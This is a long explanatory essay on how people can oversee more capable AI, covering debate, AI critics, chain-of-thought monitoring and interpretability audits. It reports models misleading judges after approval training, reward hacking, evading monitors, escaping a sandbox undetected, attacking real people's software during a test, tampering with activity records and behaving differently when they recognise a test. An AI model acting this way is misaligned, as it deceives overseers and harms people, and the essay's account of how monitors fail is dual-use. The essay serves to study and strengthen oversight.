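To settle this question, researchers would have to measure how many of an AI's errors people catch after years of working with it. They could follow a large group of overseers, have a randomly chosen half practise regularly without AI, and test everyone each year on unaided work and on cases where the AI is wrong. Employers could safely stop maintaining the manual skill if those without practice became worse at the task but caught just as many AI errors. If both abilities declined, employers would have to pay for the practice.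 The trial should include newcomers who have never done the work by hand, because experienced overseers may rely on knowledge that newcomers will have no chance to acquire.

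## Can AI assistance extend what a person can judge?

An overseer who never had the knowledge to judge an AI's work, or who has lost it, might be able to use another AI's knowledge instead. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI. For example, a programmer who can't find the fault in 3,000 lines of AI-written code may still recognise it if a second AI shows her where to look. If such help is reliable, her employer could require her to know less, or the AI that writes the code could improve without her having to learn more.

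### Critique, decomposition and debate

The simplest kind of help is AI critique, in which a second AI reads the work and lists suspected faults. The overseer judges whether each fault is real, which is usually easier than finding it. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But a critique doesn't help the overseer find faults that the critic overlooked.

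AI help seems to work well when the overseer has specific points to check. If a defendant never responds to a civil claim, a court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but someone should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. The aided reviewers sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes and rejected few additional valid claims.

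Task decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether an online shop's software is safe to release, one person might check how it stores passwords and another how it charges cards. In a version called iterated amplification, developers combine the answers to easier questions and use the result to train an AI to answer the hard one. People still have to judge each part and whether the parts cover the whole question. Zhang and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

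In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI reviews a large change to a program that another AI wrote. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a step where the function calls a software library, saying that the library doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented.

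The human judge now has to find out which version the live system runs, but she doesn't have to read the rest of the code. She also has to understand why the version settles the dispute, and to assume that the reviewer would have raised a more serious fault if there had been one.

### What the theory promises

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide much harder problems by watching two far more powerful debaters. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, which makes a million basic claims. If the main claim is false, at least one of its ten subclaims must be false, and an honest opponent can challenge that one. The opponent does the same at each level, so the judge needs to check only one of the million basic claims.

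The proof assumes that the judge is reliable on this last small question. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, because a judge who answers nine in ten correctly will decide about nine in ten debates correctly. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the judge always trusts official documentation, a dishonest debater can steer every debate towards a point where the documentation is out of date. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work from the same year showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

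The proof also assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw, which may be too hard even for a powerful AI. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is wrong. The honest debater knows there is an error somewhere but can't point to it, and so loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unintentionally in experiments in 2020. An accountant can face the same difficulty if they are sure that a company can't have made the profit it reports, but can't say which of 10,000 invoices is false.

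One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. The coder in the example would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. This prevents the debater from hiding flaws, but it also gives up most of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. In their version, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable. The estimator needs only a little more computation than the prover.

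However, an estimator can also defeat a true claim by slightly doubting many parts of it. Suppose a program is safe only if 100 independent steps all work. If each step is 99.9% likely to work, the program has about a 90% chance of being safe, but at 99% per step the chance is only about 37%. A disagreement of less than one percentage point about each step therefore decides the outcome. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one that small changes in these estimates would not overturn. For example, it could support the code with many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little.

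This protocol is sound even when arguments are unstable, because an honest estimator still wins on average against a false claim. But it isn't complete, because the prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. For safety, it is sensible to risk rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones, though this could block useful work.

A revised version of the paper, dated July 2026, corrects an error in how the original main theorem defined stability. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition is based on changes in the probability of each subclaim by itself, whereas the original used its probability given other subclaims.

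Like the 2018 proof, the new one assumes that people answer the small questions correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### How well do human judges do?

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In many experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right only half the time.

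Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested both methods in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about texts that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI debaters and advisers, the difference disappeared. The AI models of the time argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell when even a single adviser was defending one. Judges also differed in skill, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right.

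In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid a text from the judges, and found that debates helped weaker judges more when the AI models debating were stronger. But according to *Confirmation bias*, judges with a single adviser agreed with it more often as it became more capable, and their accuracy fell.

A hidden text is an imperfect stand-in for a capability gap. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand the relevant passage when a debater quotes it. A judge who knows no chemistry may not understand the relevant reaction however well a debater explains it. More recent experiments therefore use people who lack knowledge of the subject:

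| Experiment | Questions | Before help | After one AI adviser | After hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias* | Law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser group | Little-known science and technology | 51% | 49% | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues, debate group | Little-known science and technology | 41% | Not tested | 58% |

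In the first of these experiments, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the AI freely, and half also read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A participant who accepted the AI's answer to every question would have scored 75%, slightly better than either group.

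Some people noticed the AI's mistakes without knowing the subject. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the AI had originally got it wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the AI's answers to different questions, or both. An employer could test this skill. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things that the AI did not. They expect that advantage to shrink as AI improves.

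Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to debate topics such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Debate significantly improved judges' answers, but a single adviser did not. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 members, too few to show that its final score of 58% was better than guessing.

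Judges were more often right when they were confident. People who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, gave the right answer 61% of the time, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's votes also helped, and the accuracy of these group decisions rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve their answers further.

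Prior beliefs can limit how much debate improves people's judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but by only about 5 among sceptics, who most needed correcting.

The way an argument is presented can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story from a debate between two AIs. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only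 debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so such tricks may be less effective in general.

Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A company could average out this effect by running each debate in both orders. It could also teach judges what to look for. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although they may have been better judges to begin with.

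### Training an AI to win approval

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and were not trained on the judges' verdicts. An AI trained on people's approval may learn what people find convincing as well as what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that imitates their ratings.

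Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each text question and ten for each program. Training hardly improved the answers, but people approved more of them. In one version of the text task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%, although the judges were experienced programmers and spent slightly longer on the later programs. After training, many faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote, and the programs were harder to read than before.

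The size of this effect is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. An overseer therefore has good reason to ask how developers trained an AI, but she can't use the 2024 figures to predict how often it will fool her.

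An opposing AI might reduce the problem by pointing out the tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so approval rose while accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when it also saw criticism from a copy of the model, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers instead, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

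In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. In a similar experiment they cite, the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections even though the solutions became more accurate.

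No people judged these solutions, and researchers can check answers in mathematics. If the same training went wrong for an AI that writes policy advice, the problem might be harder to notice, because nobody would have a list of right answers to compare the advice with.

### As the capability gap grows

Engels tested oversight in four games between AI models of different general ability, as measured by ratings from a public chatbot comparison site. In each game, one model played the overseer and another tried to defeat it. Engels used the results to help estimate how likely "nested" oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed.

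These are the estimates for a total gap of 400 Elo points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

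Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, but debate levels off near 50%.

The results on how ability affected each side are more encouraging. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden. If these patterns held for real systems, developers could choose forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the AI being supervised.

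That condition is far from certain. The models were following instructions to misbehave in simplified games, and people would often have spotted the backdoors easily. Debate also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The percentages suggest that supervision can weaken quickly, but they don't estimate how likely a person is to lose control of a particular system.

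### Who checks the helper?

If an AI critic checks the code, someone has to check the critic. Adding a second critic, such as the second copy of Astra that OpenAI researchers use to read the first copy's output, wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to check the second critic.

Philosophers have studied a human version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches. The novice can try to answer the disputed question directly, which is unpromising because the experts know so much more, or can judge how reliable each expert is. Debate is meant to make the first approach workable by reducing the dispute to a question the novice can answer. When that isn't possible, the overseer has to judge how reliable each debater is.

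Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use, and each has a rough equivalent for AI helpers:

- The arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other. This is what a debate shows, and rhetorical tricks can distort it.
- Agreement from other experts. An overseer could ask several AI models.
- Other people's assessments of the experts, such as qualifications. For an AI, this could be an independent evaluation.
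- The experts' interests and biases. These include what training rewarded the helper for, and who sells it.
- Their track records. Someone who could never predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on time.

The last, a track record, is probably the most useful for overseers, because they can create one by planting known faults and counting how many the helper finds. They also need to check a random sample of the work the helper passed, which can take hundreds of checks if faults are rare, as it did for the conference schedule. Whoever does this must be able to recognise a fault without the helper. AI assistance can therefore reduce how many people need deep domain knowledge and how often they use it, but an organisation without anyone who has that knowledge can't tell whether its helper works.

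An overseer can easily overrate agreement between AI reviewers. A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the same is true of the two people who must confirm a biometric match. The overseer sees two approvals whether or not the reviewers share the same mistakes.

Goldman similarly argues that a novice shouldn't simply count experts, since some may only be repeating what another has said. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but denies that opinions must be independent to add evidence. A doctor who always follows a particular specialist still gives you some evidence if she chose that specialist carefully. A second copy of an AI model doesn't add this kind of evidence, because it didn't choose to follow the first.

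Some evidence suggests that AI judges benefit less from discussion when they are copies of the same model. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of seven AI judges, some of which were instructed to hold a false belief. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models, but did not help panels of identical ones. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues cite separate research in which AI judges favoured answers they had written themselves, which is a direct objection to letting a model approve the work of its own copy.

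An overseer also needs to know what behavior training rewarded in her AI helper. A critic rewarded for winning will object to good work as well as bad, so its objection means little until she has checked it. A helper rewarded for pleasing her may instead not mention a problem she would rather not have. She needs separate figures for the helper's missed errors and false alarms, as in a test of overseers.

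### What AI companies use in 2026

AI companies already rely on AI to check AI, but mostly in simpler ways than researchers have proposed. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading company uses a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. A company might use one without disclosing it, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that Google DeepMind is at least testing the idea.

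*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that after a model's initial training, developers often train it further on ratings from people or AI models, and that both can be unreliable. Companies also use AI to review code. Boris Cherny's account of how Anthropic currently works lists automatic reviews and control over the AI agents' inputs as safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this process doesn't require documentation that a person could understand.

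The judges in the experiments read both sides of every dispute, whereas a person who manages by exception sees only the cases that an automatic reviewer flags. Unless somebody also checks a sample of the cases the reviewer passed, the company won't find out how much the reviewer misses until something goes wrong.

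## Can interpretability tools supply the missing understanding?

A radiologist may know that a head-scan tool often marks the falx but not be able to tell why it did so on a particular scan. A second AI could give her an opinion, but then someone has to check the second AI. She could instead look for evidence of how the first one reached its answer, either in an explanation shown beside the output, in the reasoning some models write before answering, or in the activity inside the model. Interpretability tools, in the strict sense, examine this internal activity.

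### Explanations shown to users

Some medical tools colour the parts of an image that most influenced their answer. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia and colours a bone instead of the lungs, a doctor should become suspicious. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians do. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, sometimes with advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone over a certain age.

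| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with coloured images | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with coloured images | −9.1 points |

The images should have revealed the AI's bias, but they recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

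Explanations can also make people accept more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but no better at telling the difference.

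Interpretability tools help more when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In a 2023 study, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's advice, and found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard. Anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall, but a doctor shown a coloured patch on a scan still has to judge what the patch contains.

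A convincing explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the answer. The coloured image comes from a separate calculation that estimates which parts mattered, and the estimate can be wrong. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is more generated text, and training on people's approval may have made that text persuasive. If a loan model rejected an applicant because of her postcode but the explanation listed her low income as the reason, a bank employee would have no reason to doubt it.

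Rerunning the mortgage application with a different income would show whether income mattered, as with the applicant's age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this idea to measure how much an explanation tool improves an AI predictor's forecasts of a model's behaviour. An employer could run the same test on its overseers, which would be more informative than asking them whether they found the explanations helpful.

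### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a long problem, the model uses this text much as a person uses scratch paper, so a reader may see a plan that the final answer leaves out. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos Preview gave outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. An overseer who saw only the outputs would have missed this.

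*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by about forty researchers, recommended monitoring a model's written reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Anthropic had already shown that this reasoning can leave out important influences on the model's answer. Its researchers slipped hints into questions and found that, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

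A model's written reasoning also becomes less useful if the model can do hard work without it or can choose what to leave out. AISI measured both abilities for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model had only managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

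*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates the time horizon over a wider range of tasks. Its result is similar but less precise, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Models' control over their written reasoning has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in leading models. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to omit the content, so the test measured their ability to do it, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

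If a model's reasoning stops being informative, a monitor has only the model's actions to go on. AISI tested this by asking models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so watching actions still works when misbehaviour takes many steps.

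In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue. It found that better initial training and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

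Researchers disagree about how much of this a company could avoid. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute over Astra had worked together on the 2025 paper. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". *astra is hard to monitor* also quotes him admitting that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". CoT monitoring still has some use. According to 凤凰网科技, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning showed it, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning.

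A reader of this text also needs to know enough to recognise bad reasoning. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An overseer who didn't know which systems belonged to the test might have accepted this reasoning. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

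### Translating internal activity into English

A model's internal activity is harder to read because it consists of numbers. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of them, called an activation. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a few phrases of English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how the method works:

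1. Researchers run the model on some text and record the activation at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through. Call it h.
2. They feed h into a copy of the model, the verbaliser, at the point where a word would normally enter. The verbaliser writes four or five short fragments describing it.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Call its attempt ĥ.
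4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

The fourth step does not require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for drifting from that style.

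They score the result by comparing the reconstruction with a crude guess that always gives the average activation, h̄:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the crude guess has an average squared error of 100 and the reconstruction has one of 30, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The formula compares only numbers, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

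Šekrst and Geld base their objection on the point that the reconstructor can identify an activation from a description that is wrong about what the activation does in the model. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

Some researchers prefer to test an explanation by changing the model's internal features and seeing whether its answer changes as predicted. A team at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their analysis suggested that the model first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. But this analysis took a lot of work for one question, and the features came from a substitute model built to imitate the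 original.

Some NLA findings have passed a similar test. When Claude was writing a couplet, the description at the line break indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English speaker as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The descriptions helped them find the fault, which they could confirm by looking at the data itself.

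Optimists and sceptics disagree partly about how far to go beyond such cases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method that "does speak for itself", unlike older tools whose output trained researchers had to interpret. Anthropic admits that the method's descriptions can be wrong, and in practice it looks for recurring themes and confirms them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read only the announcement will take a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong.

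Later measurements support some of that caution. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported claims increase as training for reconstruction continues, and developed a training method that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Results on every test improved early in training, but further training could make some of them worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that passing the reconstruction test is different from tracking what the model is sensitive to. So the score developers use to train an NLA is a poor guide to how much an overseer should believe it.

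### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test whether such tools help an investigator by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of the systems that rate AI answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The result supports giving auditors more access, but doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

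In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested sets of tools separately. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
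|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper AI that makes the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper AI that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

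The three best methods don't use the model's internals. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into features that people can label. But supplying the first words of the model's answers worked in 15 of 16. Internal tools lowered the success rate by nearly 4 points on average on models with the strongest training against confessing, and those models are probably the better stand-in for an AI that is trying to hide something.

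Investigators can also fail to use a good clue from a tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A programmer who knew this form of cheating might have recognised it from those features. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap between what tools find and what investigators make of it may narrow as AI investigators become more capable.

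Anthropic's own test of NLAs also had modest results. An AI auditor using NLAs found the planted motive in 12–15% of attempts, four to five times as often as with other methods. That advantage held only when the auditor couldn't see the training data, because a keyword search of the data could find the problem in seconds. Outside overseers often lack that data, which a company auditing its own model would have.

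Internal tools would be most valuable when a model doesn't explain itself honestly. *Pando* (2026) compared models that explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Internal tools helped only if they isolated the features that drove the decision, and most failed to. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors looked for race, gender and age biases planted in medical models. They succeeded much more often with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar when auditors had internal tools, so they still did worst on models that didn't mention the bias, where an overseer most needs help.

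### Models that recognise a test

An audit can mislead if the model behaves well because it recognises the audit. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

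A model can be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so Anthropic also examines the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

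An overseer can't tell from the 43% figure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of that. It is also uncertain what the internal readings detect. Anthropic found that its NLA measure of test awareness changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the model's internal activity. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about a test.

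Here AI systems produce the readings, connect them to the model's choices and score the connection. No group of people could do this for thousands of long transcripts, so using AI to interpret AI is hard to avoid. But if the investigator and the judge misinterpret a reading in the same way, the percentage will look just as precise as if they had interpreted it correctly.

### What a doctor knows about a blood test

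Doctors rely on instruments whose workings they couldn't explain in detail. When a patient has chest pain, a doctor may order a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. She doesn't need to know the chemistry of the test, but she knows what a raised level means, that kidney disease can also raise it, and that a sample taken too early may look normal and need repeating. Researchers have also measured how often the test is wrong by comparing it with diagnoses reached by other means. The doctor understands enough about the heart and the test's failures to know when not to trust a result.

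An overseer could use an interpretability tool in this way without understanding neural networks if similar evidence existed, but so far the evidence is incomplete. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates show how often the investigator found a real one, but not how often it would report one in a model that had none. The behaviours were also planted, so testing a tool on them is like testing a troponin assay on blood samples to which a laboratory has added troponin. This is a good first check, but the assay still has to work on patients. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted ones may be easier to find.

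These tools also go out of date faster than medical tests. A troponin result means the same thing from one year to the next, but a new model may not write out its reasoning, or may represent things differently inside. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Someone would have to revalidate each tool for each new model, and that person needs to understand the tool and the model far better than the overseer who reads the result. Until a tool has been revalidated, an overseer has good reason to investigate a model after an alarming result, but not to approve one after a clean result.
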